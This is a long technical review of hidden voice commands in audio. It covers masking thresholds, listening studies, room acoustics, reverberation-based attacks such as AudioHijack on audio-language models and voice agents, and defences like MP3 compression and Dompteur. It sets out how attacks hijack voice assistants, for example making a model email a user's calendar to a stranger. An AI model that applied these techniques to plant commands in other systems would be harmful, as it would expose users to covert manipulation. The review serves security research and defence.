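The 180 answers came from the same few people and clips, and accuracy varied a lot between people and between clips. After accounting for this, Schwarzer and colleagues could not rule out guessing as an explanation for the result, though it would be unlikely if all the answers were independent. Perhaps some listeners heard something in some clips, even though the perturbation was limited to about a fortieth of the energy the masking threshold permits.

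### An automated alternative

PEAQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Audio Quality) is an ITU standard for estimating the result of a BS.1116 test without listeners. It compares a processed recording with the original using a model of the ear, then combines several measurements in a small neural network to produce a grade from 0 (imperceptible) to −4 (very annoying). It suits songs better than PESQ, which is meant for speech.

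Two of PEAQ's measurements come directly from masking. They are the average noise-to-mask ratio and the share of frames in which the added sound exceeds the masking threshold by more than 1.5 dB in at least one frequency band. The second would help with hidden commands because it detects brief excesses that an average can hide.

A good PEAQ score would be weak evidence that people can't hear a masked perturbation. The attacker has already fitted the perturbation to one model of masking, and PEAQ uses a similar one. If both models have the same flaw, such as ignoring how the added sound lines up with the peaks of the music, the score wouldn't reveal it. PEAQ's designers also fitted it to people's opinions of codec noise, and an attacker's perturbation may sound quite different.

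### What the listening tests leave out

Only three of the recordings in these masking studies were music. The 2019 and 2023 tests and Schwarzer and colleagues' ABX test all used speech, as did the transcription test from 2018. The case that a hidden command in a song would go unnoticed therefore rests largely on speech, plus 27 people's ratings of three pieces of music. (Eisenhofer and colleagues later ran a larger test, with 355 people, as part of their work on a defence.)

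Speech results may not carry over to music, which varies widely in how much added sound it masks. People also listen to speech for its meaning, which may distract them from faint noise. Someone who knows a song well, however, may notice a small change in it. Three clips are too few to show which kinds of music best keep listeners from noticing a hidden command.

Listeners' hearing and equipment also vary, and the online tests measured neither. Travers and colleagues noticed that, even with the same equipment, the volume and their own concentration changed what they could hear in altered recordings. They argue that any claim of inaudibility needs testing in a soundproof chamber with controlled headphones. Testing in a chamber is stricter, but the results still cover only the people who take part.

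Everyone in these tests knew to listen for something, unlike a person cooking with the radio on, so the tests probably overstate how often people would notice a perturbation in daily life. Practice also helped slightly. In the 2019 study, people were about three percentage points better at telling altered clips from originals in the second half of the test.

The other clips in a test also affect what people report. In a later part of the 2019 study, where some clips were obviously noisy, listeners reported noise in only 6% of the unaltered clips, down from 19% before. The researchers think the obvious noise made the unaltered clips sound cleaner. Training can have the opposite effect. After Travers and colleagues taught online workers to look for abnormal recordings, the workers called 30% of randomly selected unaltered clips abnormal, and 46% of unaltered clips that were naturally noisy.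 An audibility figure therefore means little without the figure for unaltered clips from the same test.

### Why the threshold changes in a room

With headphones, the sound at the ear is fairly close to the file. In a café, the song passes through a loudspeaker and bounces off walls and furniture. O'Reilly, Awasthi and colleagues (2021) describe how background noise and reverberation distort an attack before it reaches the microphone. They also affect the sound that reaches a listener, and can move a perturbation above or below the masking threshold.

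Let G(f) be the change in level, in decibels, between the file and the listener's ear at frequency f. It combines the volume setting, the loudspeaker and the room. If a masker at frequency m covers a perturbation at frequency f, then roughly

NMR at the ear = NMR in the file + G(f) − G(m)

Volume and distance affect both frequencies about equally, so the last two terms cancel and the prediction changes mainly in quiet passages. Anything that changes one frequency more than another is a larger problem. Small loudspeakers do this in the bass, and reflections can strengthen one frequency at the listener's position while nearly cancelling a nearby one.

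In the earlier example, a 70 dB tone at 1,000 Hz masks a 44 dB perturbation at 1,160 Hz, which is 0.6 dB below the masking threshold. Suppose the loudspeaker and room weaken 1,000 Hz by 6 dB and strengthen 1,160 Hz by 4 dB. The noise-to-mask ratio then rises from −0.6 to +9.4 dB, so the perturbation is probably audible. If they instead strengthen 1,000 Hz and weaken 1,160 Hz, the perturbation is better hidden than before.

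The recogniser's log energy at 1,160 Hz depends on the song and the perturbation at that frequency, and the room changes both by the same amount. The perturbation therefore still raises the log energy by about 14 dB, regardless of what the room does at 1,000 Hz. So a room can make a perturbation audible to listeners without making it less effective at that frequency.

Background noise makes the hidden command slightly harder to notice, but it also weakens the attack. With 45 dB of steady noise around 1,160 Hz, the masking threshold there rises slightly, from 44.6 to about 46 dB. But the noise also fills the gap in the music that the attacker was using, so the perturbation raises the log energy by only 2.5 dB instead of 14. Reverberation has a similar effect, because the echo of each note lingers into the quiet moments after it. An attacker who relies on masked gaps probably needs a stronger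 perturbation to compensate, which is easier to hear.

### Simulated rooms

An attacker can use simulated rooms to prepare a command for playback in a real one. The simulation usually uses a room impulse response, which is what a microphone would pick up if a loudspeaker played a single click, including the direct sound and all its reflections. Combining this response with a recording gives an estimate of how the recording would sound at the microphone's position. The attacker then searches for a perturbation that works in many simulated rooms.

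*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples* used 1,000 simulated rooms to create its commands and tested them in another 100. Commands made without accounting for room acoustics never worked in the test rooms. The researchers also repeated their three listening tests on the new clips.

| | For direct input, with masking | For rooms, with masking | For rooms, without masking |
|---|---|---|---|
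| Success in simulated rooms | 0% | 50% | 63–65% |
| Heard noise in a single clip | 23% | 83% | 100% |
| Picked the original from a pair | 66% | 89% | 97% |
| Called a pair different | 24% | 71% | 95% |

Commands that worked half the time in the simulated rooms were obvious to most listeners, who heard noise in only 6% of the unaltered clips. Masking still helped, but not enough to offset the larger perturbation. The success rate also seems to leave out the 19% of clips in which the search couldn't add masking and keep the command working. Counting those as failures would lower it to about 40%. But Lingvo transcribed only 31% of the unaltered clips perfectly in the same rooms, so it got the attacker's sentences right more often than the original ones.

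These searches used the masking threshold of the original file, because the threshold of the echoing sound would be different in every room. The researchers argue that the effect is similar, because a room filters the speech and the perturbation alike and most of its response fits into one of their 128-millisecond windows. The timing part of the argument seems reasonable, since in a room where sound takes half a second to die away by 60 dB, about 97% of the echo's energy arrives within 128 milliseconds. But the argument doesn't cover a room that changes the level at the masker's frequency and the level at the perturbation's frequency by different amounts.

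Listeners apparently heard the altered files rather than the simulated room sound, since otherwise they would surely have noticed echoes in more than 6% of the clean clips. The test shows that the file needed a conspicuous perturbation to work in a room, but not how conspicuous that perturbation would be to someone sitting there.

In their attacks on denoisers, Schwarzer and colleagues required the perturbation to be below the masking threshold after passing through the simulated room. This made the search much harder, so they had to relax their limit from 12 to 6 dB below the threshold, and slight crackling became audible. They applied one room response to everything, so the limit applies to a listener whose ear is where the microphone is.

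### At the ear and at the microphone

The listener may be on a sofa while the phone is on a table. Sound reaches the two positions with different reflections, so an attacker needs a perturbation that still works when it reaches the microphone and is still inaudible when it reaches the listener. The microphone may also distort loud sounds, and the device may adjust the volume or suppress noise before recognition.

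The difference grows if the song and the perturbation come from separate loudspeakers. *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2019) tried this arrangement in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb nearly all reflections. Suppose that, at a distance of one metre from its loudspeaker, the perturbation is 20 dB quieter than the song is at one metre from its own. Ignoring reflections, the signal-to-noise ratio at two positions would be:

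| Position | Distance from song | Distance from perturbation | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microphone | 2 m | 0.5 m | 8 dB |
| Listener | 1 m | 3 m | 29.5 dB |

The perturbation is faint for this listener but strong at the microphone. Someone who walks over to the attacker's loudspeaker would hear it much more clearly. Binaural unmasking would also make the perturbation easier to hear than the computed threshold predicts, because it and the music come from different directions.

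In *Room for Error*, Cullen, Marchant and colleagues (2026) propose reporting two signal-to-noise ratios for such an attack, because a single ratio can't describe it. The first measures how well hidden the sound is at its source, and the second measures how strongly it affects the recording at the victim's end. They argue that much earlier work left out the acoustics that determine whether people detect an attack.

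The study combined tests in real rooms with a simulator that ran more than 8 million evaluations. Taking acoustics into account raised the word error rates of Whisper and Wav2Vec by up to a relative 94.5%, which would turn a rate of 20% into about 39%. This figure measures how badly an attack garbles a transcript, not whether it inserts a command, and the ratio at the source doesn't replace a masking threshold. Still, separating the two measurements would make it much harder to report an attack as both quiet and effective when it isn't both at any single position in the room.

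### Real loudspeakers

The 2023 study played its altered clips through a loudspeaker in a small, fairly quiet office. One attack, which combined the masking penalty with simulated rooms, had a word error rate of 26% against the attacker's text in simulation. In the office, with the microphone half a metre away, all four attacks had error rates of about 95% or more, and none produced the complete command. (The paper's table and text differ on which attack got which rate.) The attacks did even worse at two and three metres.

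Listeners also noticed this attack easily. They called only 6% of its clips clean and none identical to the original, and they picked out the original 86% of the time. The attack's signal-to-noise ratio averaged 3.6 dB, so the perturbation had over 40% of the energy of the speech. Even at this level, the command failed in the office.

The researchers suspect that their simulation left out important effects, such as how the loudspeaker and microphone change the sound. Matching the simulated echoes more closely to the office helped one attack, which apparently did not use masking, reach a success rate of 8.4%. Two of the 50 recordings worked every time and accounted for nearly half of those successes.

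*Imperio* (2019), a room attack on Kaldi that can also use masking thresholds, did somewhat better. It tested commands in a lecture room of 77 square metres, a meeting room of 38 and an office of 31. The generic version of the attack used no prior measurements of these rooms. The lecture room gave the best results, even though its echoes lasted longest. The 2023 paper gives *Imperio*'s word error rate in the office as 74%, so most of the command was still wrong.

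*Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* reports the most encouraging result for an attacker. Its search used more than 700 simulated rooms at once and gradually increased the weight of the masking penalty. The researcher then played each altered file ten times through a small portable loudspeaker and recorded it with a laptop. Wav2Vec transcribed the command perfectly in none of the ten recordings made without the penalty and in four of the ten made with a penalty weight of 0.15. The word error rate fell from 44% to 9%.

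The penalty was meant to make the perturbation quieter, but it also made it more reliable, perhaps because of the extra searching. The program raised the penalty's weight only when the command worked in every simulated room, and reaching 0.15 took 11.5 hours instead of one. The file with the penalty was therefore adjusted much more for rooms than the file without it. A fair comparison would give both files the same number of steps.

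The perturbation was less noticeable with the penalty but still sounded like noise. The researcher had planned to raise the weight to 1, but the number of steps needed grew exponentially, and he gave up before the perturbation became inaudible. The paper doesn't describe a formal listening test, so it's unclear how many people would have noticed.

No masked command has yet both worked reliably in a real room and passed a listening test. Hiding the sound below a threshold may be the wrong strategy for a loudspeaker. Listeners rated the sounds in *GhostPrefix* (2026), an attack that doesn't rely on masking, as less natural than genuine environmental recordings but not clearly artificial. In attacks on a system that verifies speakers by their voices, O'Reilly and colleagues filtered a recording instead of adding a separate sound to it. Their project page, *Audio Adversarial Examples* (not the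 2018 paper of the same title), reports that listeners judged this less conspicuous than a masking attack by two to one.

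## Which hidden commands do not depend on masking?

A sound can be far above the masking threshold and still go unnoticed, because listeners accept it as part of the recording or have their attention elsewhere. *The unnoticed zoo* (Utz, Knauss and Carbon, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers added a 20-second electric guitar solo to the opening of Richard Strauss's *Also sprach Zarathustra*. The solo went unnoticed by 57% of the people who were counting drum beats and 19% of those who were only listening.

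Utz and colleagues suspect that the solo wasn't very surprising because rock versions of classical pieces are common. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by choosing a change that suits the recording.

### AudioHijack and the sound of a room

AudioHijack, an attack that Chen and colleagues published in April 2026, makes a clip sound as if it came from a room with some echo. They tested it on 13 audio-language models, pairing each altered clip with user requests that they hadn't used when preparing it. Their aims ranged from making a model claim that the audio was empty to making it email the user's calendar to a stranger. On average, the attack succeeded 79% to 96% of the time, depending on the aim. The main exception was SpeechGPT, where it succeeded only 15% to 42% of the time. That model represents sound with just 1,000 different units, which may be too coarse to preserve the changes.

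The researchers then sent clips to commercial voice agents. Depending on the aim, the attack worked 53% to 98% of the time on Microsoft's agent, 52% to 97% on the smaller of two Mistral agents, and 14% to 65% on the larger one, which has a different language model from the one they had prepared the clips on. They sent only clips that had already succeeded on their own copies of the models, so an attacker starting from scratch would succeed less often.

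The test of how well the changes were hidden used five carriers each of speech, music and other sounds. The table compares AudioHijack with the better of two attacks that add a perturbation to the recording. Spectral distortion measures how much the overall shape of the spectrum differs, and lower is better.

| Carrier | Signal-to-noise ratio, AudioHijack | Signal-to-noise ratio, added perturbation | Spectral distortion, AudioHijack | Spectral distortion, added perturbation |
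|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 29.3 dB | 22.2 dB | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Other sounds | 28.6 dB | 25.3 dB | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Music | 30.1 dB | 27.2 dB | 2.8 | 3.6 |

Chen and colleagues call music an ideal carrier because songs usually contain reverberation already. But music's signal-to-noise ratio was only 0.8 dB higher than that of speech, and the other sounds had less spectral distortion.

The two columns of signal-to-noise ratios also use different references. Added perturbations are measured against the original recording, while AudioHijack is measured against a harmless copy of the original with ordinary reverberation. The 30 dB figure therefore leaves out the change that reverberation itself makes to the original.

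*AdvReverb* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, compares speech altered by a reverberation attack with both the original speech and reverberated copies of it. Signal-to-noise ratios were 18.7 to 30.3 dB against the reverberated copies but below −4 dB against the originals, so the difference from the originals had more than 2.5 times the energy of the speech. Scores on PESQ, the software measure of speech quality, were above 3.1 against the reverberated copies and below 1.9 against the originals. Harmless recordings with ordinary reverberation did about as badly against the originals, so reverberation accounts for most of the difference.

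### The noise-to-mask ratio of an echo

Neither study reports a noise-to-mask ratio, and nobody else appears to have published one for these attacks, but the *AdvReverb* figures allow a rough estimate. In Johnston's formula, the masking threshold is at least 5.5 dB below the recording, and the gap is smallest for pure noise. A difference 4 dB stronger than the recording would therefore exceed the threshold by at least about 9.5 dB overall. AudioHijack imitates reverberation from the same collection of room measurements, so its ratio against the true original is probably well above zero too.

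The noise-to-mask ratio could be below zero when measured against the reverberated copy. If the signal-to-noise ratio is 30 dB and the perturbation follows the shape of the music's spectrum, the noise-to-mask ratio near 1 kHz would be −24.5 dB for noise-like music and −6.5 dB for pure tones. The perturbation in the same file could be above the threshold computed from the original song but below the one computed from the song in a room.

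A high noise-to-mask ratio against the original wouldn't prove that the change is audible, because subtracting one waveform from another can exaggerate the change. Nobody can tell if a song starts half a millisecond late, but the delay turns the peaks of a 1 kHz tone into troughs, so the difference between the two versions is a tone 6 dB stronger than the original. For the 70 dB tone in the earlier examples, the difference would be at 76 dB and model 1's threshold at 61.6 dB, giving a ratio of about +14 dB. Reverberation consists of many delayed copies of the sound, so some of its excess over the threshold is exaggerated in the same way.

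The rest is audible. Suppose a 70 dB note at 1 kHz stops, and its echo starts 10 dB lower and fades by 60 dB every half second. After 100 milliseconds, the echo is at 48 dB. In the earlier estimate of masking after a drum hit, the threshold had fallen to 40 dB by then, so the echo would be 8 dB above it. MPEG's models leave out this kind of masking, so if nothing else is playing, the echo would be about 45 dB above their threshold. Listeners can easily hear such an echo, but they hear it as the sound of a room.

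### Do people accept the echo?

People are good at ignoring reverberation. *Cortical adaptation to sound reverberation* notes that healthy listeners often notice it directly only when it is strong, as in a cathedral. According to *Listening in complex acoustic scenes*, people can also separate a sound from its echoes, though less well when the reverberation is very unlike natural reverberation. Listeners might therefore notice that a song has been altered, because AudioHijack's simulated room changes from one moment to the next, unlike a real room.

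The *AdvReverb* study tested its attack on 30 volunteers, who heard clips through earphones and from a loudspeaker half a metre away. The volunteers rated from 0 to 100 how likely each clip was to be a noisy, tampered recording. The study summarised these ratings with the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the cut-off score where the share of altered clips passing as clean equals the share of clean clips wrongly flagged. A rate of 50% means the ratings separate altered clips from clean ones no better than guessing.

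| Attack | Compared with | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added perturbation, no masking | Original recordings | 6–7% |
| Added perturbation, with masking | Original recordings | 28% |
| Reverberation | Recordings with ordinary reverberation | 37% |

In the reverberation test, even the clean clips had an echo, so listeners had to tell one echo from another. The 37% shows that the tampering was hard to spot once people accepted the echo, but the test didn't measure how many would have noticed the echo itself in a song they knew without one. The result therefore doesn't establish that reverberation hides a command better than masking does.

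Chen and colleagues ran no listening tests or other experiments with people for AudioHijack. They also left out masking-based attacks, arguing that a simple filter can remove the perturbation. Their results therefore can't show whether AudioHijack or a masking-based attack is harder to notice. CyberInsider nevertheless told its readers that the commands work "without users hearing anything unusual". That may be true in many cases, but the evidence for it is software scores and some published samples.

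The length of the altered passage may matter too. When the researchers altered 15 seconds of a longer clip, success fell from 97% in a one-minute clip to 58% in a ten-minute one. Altering 30 seconds raised it to 89%. An echo that appears only briefly in a recording might be more noticeable than one that lasts throughout, and this would be worth testing.

### Music that sounds noisy

Other attacks leave audible noise in the music and rely on listeners to attribute it to something harmless. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* collected comments from 25 people on each altered clip. One thought the music "seemed a bit fuzzy", another heard birds in the background, and another was reminded of a bad phone call. For five of the six clips, only one or two people could pick out the hidden phrase, even when given a list of choices.

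Two studies of attacks on commercial recognisers asked people whether clips sounded normal, sounded noisy or had someone talking in them. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) tested an attack called NI-Occam on 37 volunteers, using only clips that had worked on devices such as iPhones and the Amazon Echo. In *KenKu* (2023), Wu, Ma and colleagues had 50 people judge each clip. They tested both their own attack and NI-Occam, along with some unaltered songs.

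| Clips | Normal | Noisy | Someone talking | Recognised the command within two plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered songs | 83.2% | 15.4% | 1.4% | – |
| KenKu | 44.0% | 39.6% | 16.4% | 3.2% |
| NI-Occam, tested by Wu and colleagues | 18.8% | 75.8% | 5.4% | 0.6% |
| NI-Occam, original study (average over five devices) | 10.8% | 60.1% | 29.1% | 8.7% |

NI-Occam's developers considered it stealthy enough because most listeners called the clips either normal or merely noisy, and faulty equipment also makes noise. *Hearing Without Noticing?* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study as an example of poor stealth because only 10.78% of listeners found the audio normal. Both readings fit the data, but faulty equipment is a much more plausible explanation for a hiss from a cheap loudspeaker in a café than for the same hiss in a file from a music service.

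The slides for *Hearing Without Noticing?* also give 46% as the share of people who could identify KenKu's commands. In Wu and colleagues' paper, that figure is for garbled speech played without music, so it doesn't measure how well music hides a command. The equivalent figure for commands hidden in songs was 1.6% after one hearing.

*Hearing Without Noticing?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, makes the most direct case for audible commands, arguing that a listener can hear a sound without paying attention to it. Irregular peaks attract more attention than smooth noise, and dense electronic music covers more than soft piano does. The attack uses masking thresholds to choose the passage of music that would best cover a command, but the command doesn't have to stay below those thresholds, so it may be audible.

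The attack worked every time on five commercial recognition services and on three assistants, Gemini, Alexa and Doubao. In a study with 200 participants, 55.6% took the clips played through a loudspeaker for benign audio. Only 10.37% detected speech, compared with more than 43% for a baseline. The slides' conclusion that 55.6% of people "could not distinguish" the altered clips from benign music is too strong, because someone who calls a single clip normal might still hear the difference if the original came straight after it. The slides also give no figure for how many people took unaltered music for benign. In Wu and colleagues' test, 83.2% did. If the share was similar here, perhaps a third of the people who would have accepted the original song rejected the altered one.

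Steady noise can exceed the masking threshold without sounding like an attack. In *TransferBreaker* (2026), perturbations at a signal-to-noise ratio of 27 dB are an even background hiss with about a five-hundredth of the energy of the speech. Software measures suggest that people might faintly hear it between words. If the speech is at 65 dB SPL, the hiss is at 38 dB, so a threshold test would probably flag every pause, but a listener would more likely attribute the hiss to an old tape or a poor microphone than to an attack.

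What people are doing also affects what they report. *PhantomSound* (2023) asked 20 volunteers to pretend to talk to a voice assistant while a short perturbation played. Most heard it at close range, but fewer than half found it abnormal, and at two metres only 10% did. These sounds weren't hidden in music, but the results show that asking people whether they heard anything can get very different answers from asking whether anything seemed wrong.

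Attacks on audio-language models also use noise. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026), in *Attacker’s Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, made models such as Qwen2-Audio respond to a wake phrase or a request to change a calendar event, and showed that attacks can work over the air. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, reached average success rates of 72.8% to 92.6% on Qwen2-Audio with a single perturbation that works on many speech recordings. They call it imperceptible, citing a limit on its amplitude and a spectrogram that looks almost unchanged. But a faint hiss that barely shows in a spectrogram can still be easy to hear in a pause. And because the same perturbation is added to every recording, it can't follow the masking threshold of any particular one.

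### Changes in tone

Turning up a song's treble adds no new sound, but it changes the waveform, and the difference can exceed the masking threshold. Raising one frequency by 3 dB produces a difference signal 7.7 dB below the original at that frequency. With Johnston's gaps at 1 kHz, the noise-to-mask ratio is −2.2 dB for noise-like music and +15.8 dB for a pure tone. A listener may well hear the tone get louder, but would probably attribute it to the equipment or the mix.

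O'Reilly and colleagues' filtering attack on speaker verification makes changes of this general kind, and listeners found it less conspicuous than a masking attack. An attack that exceeds the masking threshold can therefore be less noticeable than one designed to stay under it, though this doesn't show that a filter could plant a command in a song.

### Four combinations of threshold and noticing

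Listeners may or may not notice a perturbation, whether it is above or below the masking threshold. All four combinations occur, but the two examples below the threshold come from attacks on speech denoisers, because no one has yet shown a planted command that stays below the threshold everywhere.

| | Listeners mostly don't notice | Listeners notice |
|---|---|---|
| **Below the threshold** | Schwarzer and colleagues' perturbations at about 16 dB below: 59% correct in a comparison test where guessing gives 50% | The same team's perturbations at 6 dB below, in simulated rooms: slight crackling |
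| **Above the threshold** | *AdvReverb*: a difference stronger than the recording itself, which people often confuse with ordinary reverberation | CommanderSong through a loudspeaker: 65% heard something abnormal |

The threshold predicts correctly in the top left and bottom right. The crackling in the top right means the computed threshold was too high for those listeners, which a better model of hearing or a larger safety margin could fix. Neither would help with *AdvReverb*, because its echo is audible, as the threshold predicts, but people don't mind it.

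AudioHijack probably belongs with *AdvReverb*, but that is a guess without a noise-to-mask ratio or a listening test. KenKu is harder to place. At its average signal-to-noise ratio of 12 dB, the noise could in principle fit under the masking threshold of a noisy song, and listeners were split, with 44% calling the clips normal.

Travers and colleagues argue that attackers should make audio seem normal at every stage where a person or program might check it, instead of trying to be imperceptible. By that standard, the attacks in the left-hand column could fail, because software may flag a recording that sounds fine to people.

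### Ultrasound

Ultrasonic commands don't fit into the table, because the sound the recogniser receives was never audible in the air. *Did you hear that?* (2018) describes Backdoor, a system that plays sound at 40 kHz, about twice the highest frequency people can hear. A microphone's output isn't exactly proportional to such sound, and this distortion creates a signal within the audible range. Backdoor used this effect to block microphones in places such as cinemas. *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation* describes VRIFLE, a later attack that interferes with a recogniser while a person is speaking to it.

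An ultrasonic command can be played in the same room as an unaltered song, so a masking threshold computed from the song's file has no perturbation to test. A CD-quality file couldn't contain a 40 kHz tone anyway, because 44,100 samples a second can represent nothing above about 22 kHz. The attack can be heard in the microphone's recording, however, and the VRIFLE paper compares the sound to continuous rifle fire.

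## What happens when a recogniser discards inaudible sound?

A command hidden below the masking threshold can only work if the recogniser receives sound that people can't hear. Defenders have tried to remove that sound by compressing the recording before recognition, or by filtering it with a masking model and training the recogniser on filtered audio. Both methods should make masking less useful for hiding commands, though neither helps much against audible attacks such as added reverberation.

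### How compression damages a masked perturbation

An MP3 encoder discards sound by rounding, which can remove components slightly above the masking threshold as well as those below it. When it rounds to multiples of a step Δ, the noise has an energy of Δ²/12, as in the calculation of perceptual entropy, but the largest component that rounds to zero has an energy of Δ²/4, three times as much. If the noise just reaches the threshold, any component less than about 4.8 dB above the threshold therefore rounds to zero.

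In the earlier example, a 70 dB tone at 1 kHz gave a threshold of 44.6 dB at 1,160 Hz, where the song had 30 dB and the attacker added 44 dB. The song and the added sound are both below the cutoff of 49.4 dB at that frequency, so the decoded file has nothing there, whether or not anyone tampered with the song, and the 14 dB rise in the recogniser's log energy disappears. The tone at 1 kHz survives, as does any small change the attacker made to it, but that change is mixed with rounding noise that can be just as strong.

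The result depends on the bit rate. With two more bits per number, the noise and the cutoff both fall by 12 dB. The attacker's sound at 1,160 Hz is then kept at about 43 dB, while the song's own sound, at 30 dB, still rounds to zero. At a higher bit rate, an encoder may therefore preserve a masked command quite accurately.

AAC, a newer codec than MP3, also uses a masking threshold to set how coarsely it rounds. Opus, a common codec for internet calls and voice messages, drops high frequencies at low bitrates. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) puts Opus's cutoff at about 4 kHz at 16 kilobits per second (kbps), so a perturbation above that frequency is lost however loud it is.

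### Tests of compression as a defence

Schönherr and colleagues compressed their own altered recordings with MP3. The compression distorted the hidden command, but Kaldi didn't recover the original text either. They noted that Kaldi's network had never been trained on MP3 audio, and predicted that doing so would only move the weakness into the audible part of the sound.

*ADAGIO* (Das, 2018) reports much the same result for DeepSpeech on 500 altered speech clips. Without compression, DeepSpeech transcribed 92.45% of the planted sentences. After compression with MP3 or AMR, a speech codec, it transcribed none of them. But the transcripts were still unusable, with word error rates against the original text of 78% for MP3 and 67% for AMR, compared with 37% for unaltered, uncompressed clips.

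Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues (2020), in *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition*, measured how much of the correct transcript MP3 compression recovers. With a recogniser trained on uncompressed speech, the share of wrong characters was 17.8% for the original clips, 62.2% for the altered ones and 57.4% for the altered ones after MP3 compression at 24 kbps. The paper reports error reductions of around 20%, measured from a stage before the altered features were converted back to sound. MP3 compression accounts for less than half of that improvement.

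The small gain is still informative, because the same compression made recognition worse when the speech contained only faint white noise. With that noise 30 dB below the speech, the character error rate rose from 19.1% to 29.1% after MP3. The codec therefore seems to have disrupted something specific to the attack, enough to outweigh the harm it does to speech. However, most of the attack's perturbations had more energy than the speech, so the experiment doesn't show what MP3 does to a perturbation below the masking threshold.

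Results also vary with the codec and the target. In *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita (2018) tested a small recogniser of ten spoken words and found that MP3 changed the output for 70.7% of altered clips, and Speex, a speech codec, for 88.5%. By contrast, *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022), which used adversarial audio to stop bots from solving spoken puzzles, found that MP3, AAC, Speex and Opus were all largely useless for recovering the words.

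### When the attacker expects compression

None of the attacks on speech in those tests took the codec into account. In 2018, *Audio Adversarial Examples* showed that an attacker who includes MP3 compression in the search can produce commands that survive it. The resulting perturbation was about 15 dB louder, with peaks more than five times as high. An increase of that size would raise a perturbation from just below the masking threshold to far above it.

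Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, put codecs in front of newer recognisers. Their attacks garble a transcript and don't plant a command. The first attack ignored the codec and gave these word error rates, compared with about 5% for Whisper and 4% for Wav2Vec 2.0 on clean speech:

| Codec before recognition | Whisper | Wav2Vec 2.0 |
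|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| MP3, 8 kbps | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Opus, 4.5 kbps | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| Three neural codecs, about 4.5 kbps | 8.9–11.1% | 5.2–6.3% |

MP3 and Opus compression halved Whisper's error rate but raised Wav2Vec's. The attack had done little harm to Wav2Vec, and compression this severe did more harm than the attack.

The defence looked much weaker once the attack allowed for MP3. With a perturbation limit ten times as high, Whisper's error rate was 105% with MP3 compression, compared with 82% without a codec, though the MP3 figure has a wide margin of error and comes from half as many clips. Neural codecs resisted the same kind of adaptive attack well, but a second attack, which modelled how a neural codec chooses its codebook entries, raised the error rate substantially. The first adaptive attack suited these codecs poorly, so it made them look safer than they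 were.

### Songs on streaming services

Roh and colleagues point out that streaming services convert uploaded songs to AAC or MP3. An attacker who uploads an altered song therefore doesn't control the file that reaches a listener's device. The service chooses the encoder, its masking model and the bit rate. The encoder can discard a perturbation that falls below its masking threshold, although at a high bit rate it may not need to. An attacker can avoid this conversion by emailing the file or putting it on their own website.

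Commands can survive compression if they don't have to be inaudible. Roh and colleagues attacked three audio-language models with audio compressed by Opus, MP3 or AAC. An ordinary perturbation of the waveform worked at most 26% of the time on speech, even though the search for it had taken Opus into account. That success rate hardly changed between 64 and 192 kbps, so compression may not have been the main reason the attack usually failed.

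A perturbation designed around what codecs preserve did far better. On music, it was meant to make the model declare that a song was made by a human or matched no copyrighted work. At 128 kbps, it succeeded for 85% to 100% of songs after MP3 compression and 65% to 89% after AAC, depending on the model and the verdict. On spoken banking requests, AAC almost completely stopped the attack for two of the three models.

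Roh and colleagues attribute music's advantage over speech under AAC to its bass, which raises the masking threshold and so, they argue, protects the perturbation. This seems backwards, since a higher threshold lets the encoder round more coarsely. Perhaps the encoder spends many bits on loud bass, and more of the perturbation is at those frequencies in music than in speech.

These perturbations were large. The signal-to-noise ratio averaged 3.9 dB for one set of songs and 0 dB for the other, so the difference from the original had about 40% of the song's energy in the first set and 100% in the second. By Johnston's formula, even pure noise can hide only a sound with up to 28% of its energy. Roh and colleagues accept that the added energy is audible. They think a casual listener wouldn't find the music obviously corrupted, but they give no listening test to support this.

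Other results for audio-language models are mixed. Sadasivan and colleagues concluded that simple processing, such as a neural codec or noise reduction, could counter their attacks. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) found that MP3 and AAC at 128 kbps weakened an attack on some models but barely affected it on others. None of these studies sent a command below the masking threshold through a streaming service, so whether one would survive is unknown. Compression probably destroys many fragile commands by accident, but a service can't rely on it to stop an attacker who prepares for it.

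### Dompteur's design

Dompteur, French for "tamer", is a modified version of Kaldi that Eisenhofer and colleagues built in 2021. They assumed that attacks on recognisers will always exist, and tried to make the successful ones audible. Instead of compressing the sound, Dompteur computes a masking threshold from the recording it receives, using the MPEG-1 model, and deletes every component that isn't far enough above it:

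keep component (t, k) only if S(t, k) > H(t, k) + Φ

S is the level of the recording at frame t and frequency line k, H is the threshold, and Φ is a margin in decibels. At a margin of zero, Dompteur deletes the sounds that the model predicts are inaudible. At 12 dB, it also deletes sounds up to 12 dB above the threshold, many of which people can hear.

A second filter removes everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz, since speech contains little useful information there. The researchers then retrained Kaldi from scratch on filtered *Wall Street Journal* recordings. An ordinary codec defence skips this retraining, so its recogniser has to process a kind of damaged audio that it wasn't trained on.

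The band limit improved recognition slightly but did little for security. Without masking, it cut the word error rate on ordinary speech from 5.90% to 5.55%. Against versions of Kaldi that had only a band limit, 18 of 20 attacks worked with a band of 300 to 7,000 Hz, and 11 of 20 worked with 300 to 3,000 Hz. The successful perturbations were about equally loud in both cases, because the attack moved its energy into the remaining band. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Shen, 2025) suggests a low-pass filter as a defence for Whisper, but these results are a reason for caution.

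### Evidence that recognisers use inaudible sound

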